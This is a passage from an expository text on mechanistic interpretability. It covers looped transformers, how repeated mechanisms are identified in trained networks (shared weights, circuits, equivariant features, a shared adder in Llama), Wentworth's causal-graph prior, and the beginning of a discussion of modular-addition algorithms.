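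The layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so its causal graph contains copies of the block at successive depths. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early model of this kind, which repeatedly updates the vectors at all positions in parallel. In one version, each position can stop after a different number of passes. On a set of reading tasks, positions took an average of 2.3 passes when a question depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three.

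### Unrolling a two-layer block

Suppose a block has two layers, A and B, and runs six times. Unrolled, it is a network of twelve layers in the order A, B, A, B and so on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each run of a layer a virtual layer, so the block's two layers give twelve virtual layers. With an input of 35 tokens, the graph has 35 × 12 = 420 residual stream vectors, not counting the embeddings.

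If h₀ stands for the embeddings and F for the whole block, then

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t) \qquad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \ldots, 5.$$

In Rabel and Runge's notation, layer A's region of applicability is virtual layers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and layer B's is the other six. The first pass doesn't need a separate region, because the embeddings serve as its previous state. Changing a weight in A affects six virtual layers, while overwriting an activation directly affects only one.

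Many looped models share most but not all of their weights. Dehghani and colleagues add a code for the step number to the state before each pass. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser give each pass its own normalisation and bias parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes giving each pass its own small correction to a shared weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and six passes, with each correction built from eight pairs of vectors, this takes 1,096,000 parameters, compared with 1,000,000 for full sharing and 6,000,000 for separate matrices.

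The passes of these models aren't exact copies if we count the differences between them as part of the mechanism. We can make them copies by treating the step number or the correction as an input instead, as with the loop whose multipliers varied.

### Same weights, same mechanism, same step

We can now separate three claims about a looped network:

- The passes use the same weights.
- The passes have the same mechanism, which means that they would turn any given incoming state into the same outgoing state.
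- Each pass performs the same step of an algorithm, such as moving one place along a path.

The first claim implies the second if nothing else distinguishes the passes, but the second doesn't imply the first, because different weights can compute the same function (see the next section). Neither implies the third, because the passes receive different states.

The Collatz rule, for example, halves a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The mechanism is the same on every pass, but some passes halve the number and others roughly triple it. We could also say that every pass performs the same step, "apply the Collatz rule", so the third claim is not definite until we say which step we mean.

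*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) gives a reason for sharing weights that assumes one block can perform different operations. Suppose a task consists of several operations, and the training examples contain them in only some of the possible orders. A transformer with separate layers might learn each operation only in the layers where it came up during training. With shared weights, an operation learned for one pass is available in every pass, so the network could apply the operations in new orders.

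The state can even contain a whole program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose weights by hand so that a nine-layer block, run in a loop, could execute any program written with a single type of instruction. The instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given line if the result is 0 or less. Part of the state, the program counter, records which line comes next. On each pass, the block fetches that line, carries it out and updates the counter. The version in *ALTA* (2024) needs only three layers per instruction and also lets the program it runs rewrite its own instructions.

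*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers that have attention but no MLPs. A looped transformer with fixed weights can reproduce any such transformer with separate layers if we choose the right embedding, which encodes the other network's weights in the state. The construction uses a larger state than the network it reproduces. For any six-layer network with one head per layer and 64 numbers per position, it uses 896 numbers per position. With two heads per layer of the same size, it uses 20,224. The result also holds with probability 1 when the fixed weights are chosen at random.

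Shared weights therefore don't prevent six passes from performing six unrelated operations. But these results concern what a looped transformer can do, and Giannou and colleagues warn that their construction has nothing in common with how people train language models. We need experiments to find out what trained blocks do.

### Walks around a graph

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow arrows between ten nodes. Each node has one arrow in and one arrow out. The input lists the arrows in any order, then gives a starting node and the number of arrows to follow, from 1 to 8. For example, if the arrows run from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, with 9 leading back to 0, then following eight arrows from node 3 leads to node 1.

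They trained two kinds of model, both with a two-layer block. D8L8 runs the block eight times, and D8L6 runs it six times, like the model we unrolled above. They scored only the final answer during training. A D8L6 model can't solve an eight-hop problem by moving one node per loop, because it has only six loops.

To follow a model's progress, they applied its output layer after every loop and recorded the most common prediction. For eight-hop problems, the table shows how many nodes this prediction advanced in each loop after the first. The nodes form a single cycle, so an advance of 8 could also be a move two nodes back.

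| Model | Nodes advanced per loop, from loop 2 |
|---|---|
| D8L8, seed 9 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| D8L8, seed 11 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| D8L8, seed 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| D8L6, seed 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| D8L6, seed 4 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 |

The seed is the number that sets a network's random starting weights. Five of the twelve D8L8 models advanced one node per loop, as a programmer might expect.

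The first row is consistent with a single repeated step, "move two nodes, or stop if you have arrived", provided that the state records how far there is to go. That step doesn't fit the fourth row, where the model slows from two nodes at a time to one while its target is still more than one node away. However, both rows show predictions read through the output layer and combined over thousands of examples. A loop that leaves the prediction unchanged may still be computing something, so Wu and colleagues went on to intervene.

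### Choosing the next move

They took the D8L6 model with seed 6, ran it for six loops on an eight-hop problem, and called the correct answer u. They then trained a linear layer J to adjust the state before one more loop:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)).$$

The weights of F stayed fixed. One version of J had the node one hop beyond u as its target, and another had the node two hops beyond u. In causal terms, J is a soft intervention on a single copy of the state.

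On new graphs, the extra loop reached the one-hop target 48.2% of the time without J and 99.6% of the time with the one-hop version of J. With the two-hop version, it reached the two-hop target 98.2% of the time. The same block with the same weights can therefore advance one or two nodes, depending on the state it receives.

J is linear and adjusts each token separately, so it can't combine information from the tokens that list the arrows. This limits the concern from the previous section that a flexible map can do an algorithm's work itself. In a later test with two extra loops, Wu and colleagues read the answer after the second J but before the block ran again, and it was correct in only 0.66% of cases, so the block still had to do most of the computation.

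They got further evidence by changing how the block was trained. They made five pairs of D8L8 models, and the models in each pair had the same starting weights and training inputs. One model in each pair learned only from the answer after loop 8. The other also had to predict the first node of the walk after loop 1, the second after loop 2, and so on. They then trained new versions of J for each model.

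| Training | Extra loop without J | One-hop accuracy with J | Two-hop accuracy with J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | Moves one node | 100% | 13.2% |

If J supplied the algorithm, we would expect similar results for both kinds of model. Wu and colleagues conclude that J selects from operations that the block has already learned. The stepwise models may still have a two-hop operation despite the 13.2% result, since another kind of map might select it.

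### Where attention looks

Wu and colleagues next tested how the state changes what the block does. They copied the attention pattern (the numbers A_ij) from one run to another without copying the information it selects. They chose three D8L6 models because the models' predictions advanced by both one and two nodes.

Suppose the first run is at node C, and its graph has an arrow from C to D. The second run is at node A, and its graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. If we copy a head's attention pattern from the first run into the second, the head should follow C's arrow in the second graph, giving E. If we copy the head's whole output instead, the answer should be D. The models gave E in 77.8% of cases when the pattern was copied and D in 80.9% when the whole output was copied.

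They then ran the same input with the one-hop and two-hop versions of J and swapped the second layer's attention patterns between the runs. Patterns from the two-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers in the one-hop run from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Whether the model takes one hop or two therefore depends largely on which positions the second layer attends to, though the incomplete switch suggests that other parts of the state matter too.

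Copying patterns from a run with the one-hop J into a run without it gave a weaker result, raising one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying them in the other direction lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%.

Wu and colleagues repeated the pattern experiments in Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs a stack of 48 layers four times. The model read sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and had to say who held the letter after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned it on one to four steps, then trained a J on one to eight. On 256 eight-step questions, the model got none right without J and 251 right with it. Copying only the patterns of sixteen heads in the fourth loop from the run with J gave 248 correct answers, while copying those heads' patterns from the wrong loop gave none.

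This result shows that attention carries the effect of J in a large model as well. It doesn't repeat the choice between one hop and two, and it comes from a single fine-tuned version of Ouro.

### Longer sequences of moves

Using J before every loop soon failed in the original D8L6 model. If J only set the length of the next move, we could have walked as far as we liked this way. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model reached the right node after each number of extra loops.

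| J before every loop | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 99.6 | 93.6 | 57.9 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Two-hop | 98.0 | 68.1 | 23.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

Random guessing among ten nodes would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the order of the moves. One hop followed by two reached the right node in 65.3% of cases, and two followed by one in 74.5%, although both should end at the same node.

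We can describe this failure as a failed causal abstraction. The high-level model has variables for the current node and the length of the next move. It predicts the first extra loop almost perfectly, but it leaves out something in the state that affects later loops. The mechanism F hasn't changed, so the new states must differ from those J learned to work on.

The successful sequences also differ between models. Wu and colleagues tested four other D8L6 models, three of which normally advance two nodes per loop until they reach the answer. These three succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases with a pair of two-hop moves, but only 18% to 23% with a pair of one-hop moves.

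Training J for repeated use helps on tasks as long as those in training, but not on much longer ones. In another experiment, a network had to apply a series of relations, such as "take relation 5, then relation 12", to a starting item. A J trained on series of up to 16 relations raised accuracy on series of 4 to 16 from 2.5% to 99.9%. On series of 25 to 32, accuracy was below 2% with or without J.

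### A steady speed set by training

Some looped networks repeat a recognisable step. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave networks a list of rearrangements of a few objects. At each position in the list, the network had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They found that a typical network worked from left to right, solving a fixed number of positions in each loop.

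That number depended on how many loops the network had during training. For lists of n rearrangements of four objects, the median speeds were:

| Loops allowed in training | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

The networks thus learned to work about as fast as their training required. Weight sharing gave each network a repeated mechanism, but the training conditions determined the size of the step.

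To check that this was more than a pattern in the predictions, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position and loop, then ran the remaining loops. The change never caused errors at earlier positions. Later positions that the network had already solved stayed correct, while those it had not yet solved became wrong, and the boundary between them moved at the measured speed. For these networks, we can state the third claim in a precise, testable form: each loop extends the solved part of the list by a fixed number of positions.

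Sharing weights also affected which algorithm the networks learned. According to Zhang and colleagues, transformers with separate layers tend to learn to combine rearrangements in parallel on this kind of task. Their looped networks worked from left to right even when they had the position information that a parallel method would need.

### A deeper transformer or a repeated program

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compare two views of a looped language model, as "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" and as "one programme run repeatedly". They study Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. Huginn has two ordinary layers, then a core of four layers that it runs repeatedly, then two more ordinary layers. With 16 passes through the core, it has 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 virtual layers.

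Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a matrix that describes how small changes to the state at one virtual layer affect the state at a later one, the target. For a source layer v and a target t, it is

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 passages of text. This J has nothing to do with Wu and colleagues' linear layer. Wang and Reid measured how alike these matrices were by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices are the same up to scale.

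| Model and target | Matrices compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, final state | Same layer in different loops | 0.676 |
| Ouro, final state | All pairs of virtual layers | 0.711 |
| Ouro, end of each loop | Same distance from the target | 0.885 |
| Ouro, end of each loop | Different distances | 0.716 |
| Huginn, end of pass 8 or 12 | Same distance from the target | 0.9991 |
| Huginn, end of pass 8 or 12 | Shifted by one pass | 0.43 |

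Sharing weights makes no visible difference in the first two rows, which supports the first description. However, the matrices repeat when measured within each loop, and in Huginn they are almost identical. Wang and Reid conclude that each description is right from a different point of view.

The factorial program shows why both can be true. On the input 5, raising the result of call 3 by 1 raises the output by 5 × 4 = 20, while raising the result of call 2 by 1 raises it by only 5. Every call multiplies in the same way, but a call's effect on the output also depends on its place in the graph, which determines how many multiplications are still to come.

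High similarity between loops is weaker evidence for the third claim than it seems. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a state h satisfies F(h) = h, further loops leave it unchanged, so those loops will match perfectly in any comparison. A network could reach such a state after three loops, stay there for the next ten, and still appear to show regular repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the early loops, before the state settles.

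This may account for part of the similarity in the table. Wang and Reid found that Ouro's prediction after loop 3 matched its final one for 92% of tokens, and that the matrices for loops 3 and 4 had a similarity of 0.988. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 loops and found that Huginn's states settle quickly. Of the four models, only a smaller version of Ouro kept drifting.

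A looped network's state can stop changing from one loop to the next but still change within each loop. Suppose layer A adds 3 to a number, and layer B halves the result and adds 1. Whatever number we start with, the state approaches a cycle in which A turns 5 into 8 and B turns 8 back into 5. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a whole block has reached a fixed point, so has each layer inside it, and these fixed points can differ between layers. In three of their models, the state followed such a cycle.

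They also measured how widely attention spread its weight over the text. The spread rose and fell in the same way in every loop, and in most of the models this profile resembled that of one full pass through a comparable ordinary transformer. When they ran Ouro for more loops than in training, the profile drifted. A repeated profile is consistent with a repeated algorithm, but it describes only how attention spreads, not what the network computes.

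### What passes from one loop to the next

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the steps of an algorithm can be read directly from Huginn's states between passes, using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, 6 should become a likely prediction before 7 does. On the 67 suitable problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly as predictions in the first few passes, and the final answer was ahead from the start.

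The result also depended on how Lu and colleagues decoded the states. One method applied only the model's final output step, and the other ran the model's last two layers first. After the fourth layer of the core, the first method produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the second produced numbers. After the first layer, only the second method failed to produce numbers. They therefore found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out, and they suggest activation patching as a better test.

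Wang and Reid's lens revealed more structure in Ouro. When they gave the model a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, then "Italy" in the second. For "47 + 38", the answer settled only in loop 4.

"Italy" was present in both loop 2 and loop 3, but the lens could not carry it from one to the other. Ouro is trained to make a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid think that each loop turns its conclusions into this readable form and that the next loop has to work out the underlying concept again. When they edited a concept, they had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop, because a later loop would otherwise restore the original. Editing the concept in only one loop could therefore make it wrongly appear to have little effect.

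In Huginn, an answer found in the second or third pass stays readable until the end because every pass receives the encoded input, which the causal graph shows as an arrow from the input to each pass. Wang and Reid tested these arrows by replacing the encoded input partway through a run with that of a prompt that differed by one word. The final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few of the 16 passes received the new input. Drawing Huginn as a simple chain of states would leave out these arrows and make the lasting answer look like memory.

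## Finding repeated parts that training produced

Weight sharing guarantees that a network contains copies of a mechanism. Without it, training may or may not produce copies, so we have to check whether it did. Wentworth raised a general form of this problem in 2019, when he proposed representing programs as causal graphs with repeated parts. He asked how to learn such a graph from data when we can observe some of the system's internals.

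### Looking inside the box

He started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting data from an unknown source. It gives every possible program a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then discards the programs that conflict with the data and predicts with the rest.

Solomonoff induction learns only from a source's output. In Wentworth's example, the source is a Python program that runs on a server and answers web requests. Besides reading those answers, someone could open the server and measure its voltages with an oscilloscope. Readings from even a few wires might rule out many programs that give the right answers.

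Wentworth pointed out that we wouldn't get the graph by treating these readings as more data for Solomonoff induction to predict. If the readings were 1, 3, 6 and 10, for example, the loop that sums numbers would fit them, and so would the program that computes each partial sum from scratch.

He therefore suggested putting the prior on causal graphs instead. A graph's weight depends on the length of its description, and the only way to shorten a description is to define a subgraph once and reuse it. An infinite graph can still have a positive weight if its repeated parts give it a finite description.

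### Counting the bits

A circuit that adds two binary numbers shows how much reusing parts can shorten a circuit's description. Each column has five gates, which combine two digits with the carry from the previous column to produce a digit of the sum and a new carry. Describing a gate takes 2 bits for its type, if there are four types, plus an address for each of its two inputs. An adder with eight columns has 17 inputs and 40 gates, so an address takes 6 bits, a gate takes 14 bits and the whole circuit takes 560.

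Now suppose we define a column once. It has only three inputs and five gates, so an address inside it takes 3 bits and the five gates take 40. Another 6 bits specify which two gates are the outputs. Each of the eight copies then needs three 6-bit addresses for its inputs, which adds 144 bits and brings the total to 190.

| Columns in the adder | Bits if we list every gate | Bits if we define a column and copy it |
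|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 8 | 560 | 190 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,774 |

Reusing a definition makes the description longer if there is only one column, but shorter once there are two. If a definition can also contain a copy of itself, as in the factorial program, the description hardly grows with the number of columns.

This prior affects what we should expect of parts we haven't seen. Suppose a probe shows that seven columns use the same five gates, but we can't probe the eighth. Any particular other design for that column would need its own definition, and if that also took 46 bits, the design would have 2⁴⁶ times less prior weight than another copy. Many other designs are possible, but the circuit's outputs rule out those that add incorrectly. The prior only makes explicit how strongly we assumed that parts repeat, and doesn't prove that the eighth column is a copy.

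### Is this just Solomonoff induction again?

One commenter suspected that the proposal changed very little. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with an added interpreter of fixed length. Switching languages therefore changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. If graphs with repeated parts can run any program, the new prior might differ from Solomonoff's by at most a constant factor.

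The commenter's example was Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. The causal graph is a single node with three parents, copied along the row and through time, but Rule 110 can run any program if given a suitable starting row.

Wentworth replied that the sequence 123123123… contains copies of itself, while 123456789101112… has a pattern but never repeats. He wanted a prior that shortens only descriptions of the first kind of sequence, and thought this was enough because writing out a program's graph produces only repeated subgraphs. Another commenter answered that we could rebuild a patterned graph from identical blocks if the blocks read some additional state, which would lengthen the description by a fixed amount.

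The objection is right if we only want to predict outputs. A loop that adds 1 and prints the result produces Wentworth's second sequence, and its graph has repeated parts even though the digits don't repeat. The constant can still matter when data are scarce, as it did for the eighth column, but its influence fades as data accumulate.

The objection fails if we want to know the graph itself. Rule 110 can run the summation loop and give the same outputs, but its variables are cells instead of partial sums, so it allows different interventions. Similarly, suppose an engineer writes a short script that lays out a chip, using the digits of π to decide which gates to connect. The script is a short description of the wiring in an ordinary programming language, but the chip doesn't contain the script. A description that can only reuse parts has to list nearly every wire.

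A trained network is like this chip. The training code, the data and the random seed determine its weights. For a toy task whose data come from a script, these may take far fewer bits to describe than the weights do. But such a description covers how someone made the network, not how it computes an answer. Wentworth's prior excludes such descriptions, and this seems a better argument for the prior than his two sequences.

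He left open whether anyone could compute with such a prior. If the graph is finite and we can see all of it, and descriptions can't use recursion, we could in principle try every description in order of length. If descriptions can use recursion, some never finish producing an output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

### Learning a template

Methods for learning ordinary causal graphs already existed, but Wentworth noted that some worked only on very small systems or with enormous amounts of data, and that others needed a lot of computation. The methods also generally didn't look for repeated parts.

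Knowing which parts are copies makes learning easier because we can pool their data. One run of the eight-column adder gives eight observations of the same mechanism, which has only eight possible combinations of inputs. Ejaz and Bareinboim got this benefit by using the same small network for every car, but they specified which objects were cars and how they were related. Discovering the copies as well is harder, and Wentworth described it as an open question.

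Unlike the engineer with the oscilloscope, we know every arrow in a neural network and can read every value. We still have to find out which parts are alike. The studies below use several methods and find more than one kind of similarity.

### Neurons that can merge

Neurons that always have the same value are the simplest copies to look for, and a graph fibration can merge them. In *The role of fibration symmetries in geometric deep learning*, Velarde, Parra and colleagues (2026) merged neurons during training when their activations matched, which made networks more efficient to train and run.

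Boldi and colleagues compared incoming weights instead of activations in trained networks. Exact matching removed nothing, so they allowed an error of up to ε, measured relative to typical differences within each layer. They tested two networks that classify handwritten digits, one fully connected and one convolutional, and VGG16, a larger convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

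| Network | ε | Units | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0 | 400 | 267,000 | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 305 | 210,000 | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 169 | 121,000 | 79.6% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0 | 176 | 80,200 | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 166 | 74,700 | 98.89% |
| | 0.5 | 18 | 2,100 | 14.7% |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 0 | 5,248 | 15.25 million | 94.16% |
| | 0.35 | 3,233 | 6.75 million | 90.18% |
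| | 0.40 | 2,493 | 4.32 million | 10.0% |

VGG16 lost more than half its parameters and four percentage points of accuracy, but a slightly larger error tolerance reduced its accuracy to chance. Boldi and colleagues attribute this collapse to their method, which lets every neuron use its full error allowance. Methods that merge only tight clusters lose accuracy more gradually but don't guarantee a limit on the error.

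These results suggest that many neurons have nearly the same value as another neuron. Accuracy alone doesn't prove this, because merging two neurons is also harmless if neither affects the output much. We could check by merging the same number of neurons that don't match and seeing whether accuracy falls further.

The method also misses some kinds of copy. In a convolutional network, Boldi and colleagues treat each channel (the set of values that one filter produces across the picture) as a node and compare the filters' weights directly. A filter and its mirror image have different weights, so the method keeps them separate even if they detect the same thing facing in opposite directions.

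### Rotated and mirrored features

The one-dimensional filter from the previous section, ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ), detects where brightness rises, and its mirror image, ReLU(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁), detects where it falls. The first filter gives 5, 0, 0 on the pixels 2, 7, 7, 7. The second gives 0, 0, 5 on the reversed pixels 7, 7, 7, 2, which is the first filter's output in reverse order.

Features are equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input changes them in a corresponding way, and invariant if it doesn't change them at all. Convolution makes features equivariant to shifts, but it doesn't provide rotated or mirrored versions of each filter, so any such versions have to come from training.

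*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) found families of these features in ordinary image classifiers, such as detectors for curves at different angles, and found that symmetric weights connect the families. In the small example, a later neuron that detects an object facing left would use the first filter the same way that a neuron detecting the object facing right would use the second.

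If the weights match throughout, the members of a family have the same mechanism, up to a rotation or reflection, but usually have different values on any given picture. They are therefore more like the calls of the factorial program than like neurons that a fibration can merge. We could describe such a family by defining one member and listing the angles of the others. This counts as reuse if we allow a copy to be rotated as well as moved.

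Olah and colleagues identified the families by hand. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) automated part of this work with dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of features that can describe each activation pattern as a combination of only a few. A crosscoder matches features across layers or models, and a group crosscoder matches them across transformed versions of the same picture. The group crosscoder recovered many of the families that Olah and colleagues had found. Matched features respond in corresponding ways, but we need to compare their weights to know whether they have the same mechanism.

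Training seems to create symmetry in the weights. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) measured the symmetry of the filters in VGG16 and confirmed that it was not there before training. Symmetry was consistently high in models trained to classify objects and scenes, where turning a picture doesn't change the right answer, but not in a model trained to count heads. This symmetry is within filters, so it doesn't show that one filter is a copy of another.

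*SEIS* (2026) compares a network's response to a picture with its response to a slightly altered version. The alterations were rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the picture's size and changes in scale of up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The high early score is weak evidence for learned copies, because convolution already guarantees part of it and a filter will often respond similarly to an edge turned by only a few degrees.

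### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around it. The paper also tested whether the model uses the same addition for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

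The researchers first ran distributed alignment search on each task separately. In all four tasks, the model combined the two inputs in the layer 18 MLP, at the last token of the prompt. Patching to change the starting month, weekday or hour succeeded more than 95% of the time just before that MLP. Just after it, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, while patching the answer worked almost every time.

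Next they patched between tasks. If the model uses one adder, patching from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. This worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Patching from questions about months into plain sums never produced the name of a month, and it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

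These patches also gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, even though both sums lead to September. When the model named the wrong month, patching showed that it had still computed the right sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, it could reach 30 and then fail to convert 30 to June.

The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. They looked for neurons that write strongly to the part of the residual stream that carries the answer, and found 28 for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28 for plain sums, except one for hours. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

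The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle of a different length, which can be 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 represent 22 as the positions 0, 2, 2 and 2. No circle has length 7, 12 or 24, which would suit weekdays, months or hours. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off those two makes the model more likely to choose an answer next to the right one.

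Individual neurons behaved alike across months, weekdays and hours, although shared neurons could have done different work in each task. One neuron, for example, responded in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. The researchers also trained linear probes on plain sums alone to read the sum's position on each circle, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This makes it unlikely that the shared variable is a parasite feature that they created by fitting a map to each task. However, they had to exaggerate the change tenfold, so later layers may also use other information.

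There is good evidence that the four tasks share a mechanism, since they use the same neurons and weights. This repetition differs from the copies in a loop, because each run uses the adder only once. It is most like a function that several parts of a program call. The evidence covers only the addition step in one model. The researchers didn't study how Llama converts 14 to February, or whether it uses the same neurons to find the month four months before July.

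### Shared heads and circuits

Other researchers have compared whole circuits from different tasks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these comparisons. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for working out who receives an object shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for naming an object's colour. In Llama-2 7B, Dutta and colleagues found that heads chosen for only one subtask of step-by-step reasoning kept over 90% of the accuracy on all the subtasks. Lan and colleagues found that circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months share parts, but these parts transfer only partially between tasks.

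Shared heads are weaker evidence than the shared adder, because a head can pass on different information in different tasks and its output can go to different places. In the task about who receives an object, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that the same head can carry entirely different signals when the prompt is worded differently, even though its general role stays the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether circuits that look different have different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They chose the words from four bands, from less common to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. To find the circuits, they used an automatic method that removes an arrow from the network's graph if removing it hardly changes the output.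 They repeated this three times for each of five Pythia models in each of the five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, but in the largest model most of the variation came from the search itself. In that model, circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined arrows, and circuits from repeated searches within the same band shared only 38.5%.

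A difference in performance might also suggest separate mechanisms. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. But the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained much of the circuits for common words.

To test for specialisation directly, the researchers took the arrows that appeared in every condition and added those found in only one. If the added arrows did something specific to their own band, they should help mainly there. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random arrows raised it by 1 point.

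In the four larger models, the arrows common to all five conditions left some accuracy missing, and using the arrows that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of it. Patching activations between bands produced the predicted word at least 94% of the time, and changing the band made almost no difference.

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the same method found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The result for Pythia is therefore good evidence that one copying mechanism serves all four bands at the level of whole heads and MLPs, though there could still be finer differences inside a head or between token positions.

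The 75 circuits are therefore incomplete and partly interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism, not 75 copies of it, or even five. This is because the network has several routes for the same information, and the search keeps only some of them.

The study also weakens some of the earlier evidence for shared circuits. In many comparisons, researchers count a head as part of a circuit and then keep all the arrows leading out of it, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the score of the common core by 85 percentage points. Two tasks that share only heads can therefore seem to share a working circuit.

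### Searching for short descriptions of the weights

All these studies begin with a task, a transformation or pairs of neurons to compare. Parameter decomposition is closer to Wentworth's idea because it searches for a short description of a network's mechanisms. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from 2025, looks for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few components mattering for any one input. A component is simple if its weight matrices have low rank, meaning that they contain few independent patterns.

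Such a decomposition could reveal reuse like Llama's, because the component for addition would matter for questions about months as well as plain sums. It would be less useful for finding separate copies. In the handmade network that compares two pairs of bits, the comparisons have separate weights, so the method would count the complexity of each one separately. The second comparison takes the difference between its inputs in the original version, as the first one does, but takes their sum in the altered version. Its weight matrix has rank one in both versions, so the network with two matching parts is no simpler by this measure.

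Wentworth's prior would assign it a higher probability, because the second comparison could reuse the first one's definition. For parameter decomposition to favor it too, we would have to penalize a component less when it is a moved copy of another. For trained networks, we would also have to decide how exact the copy must be and which rotations to allow.

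## What the mechanism tells that behaviour does not

Finding a network's causal graph takes a lot of work, and the result is usually incomplete. Someone who cares only about what a network does might ask why testing its outputs isn't enough. The usual answer is an argument about inputs that nobody has tested:

- Any finite set of tests is consistent with more than one process.
- Different processes can give different outputs on untested inputs, or after further training.
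- Someone who knows the process can therefore predict a network's behaviour better than someone who knows only the test results.

The first claim is clearly true of programs, because a lookup table can match the summation loop on every tested number and give wrong answers for the rest. We need evidence that it holds for trained networks, because training might produce the same process every time.

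### Clock and pizza

The best-known evidence that training can lead to different processes comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two methods the networks learned.

Both methods first place the numbers around a circle. If there are p numbers, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets the distance between neighbours. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

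The clock method adds the angles. This gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores points as coordinates, so adding angles requires it to multiply numbers from the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

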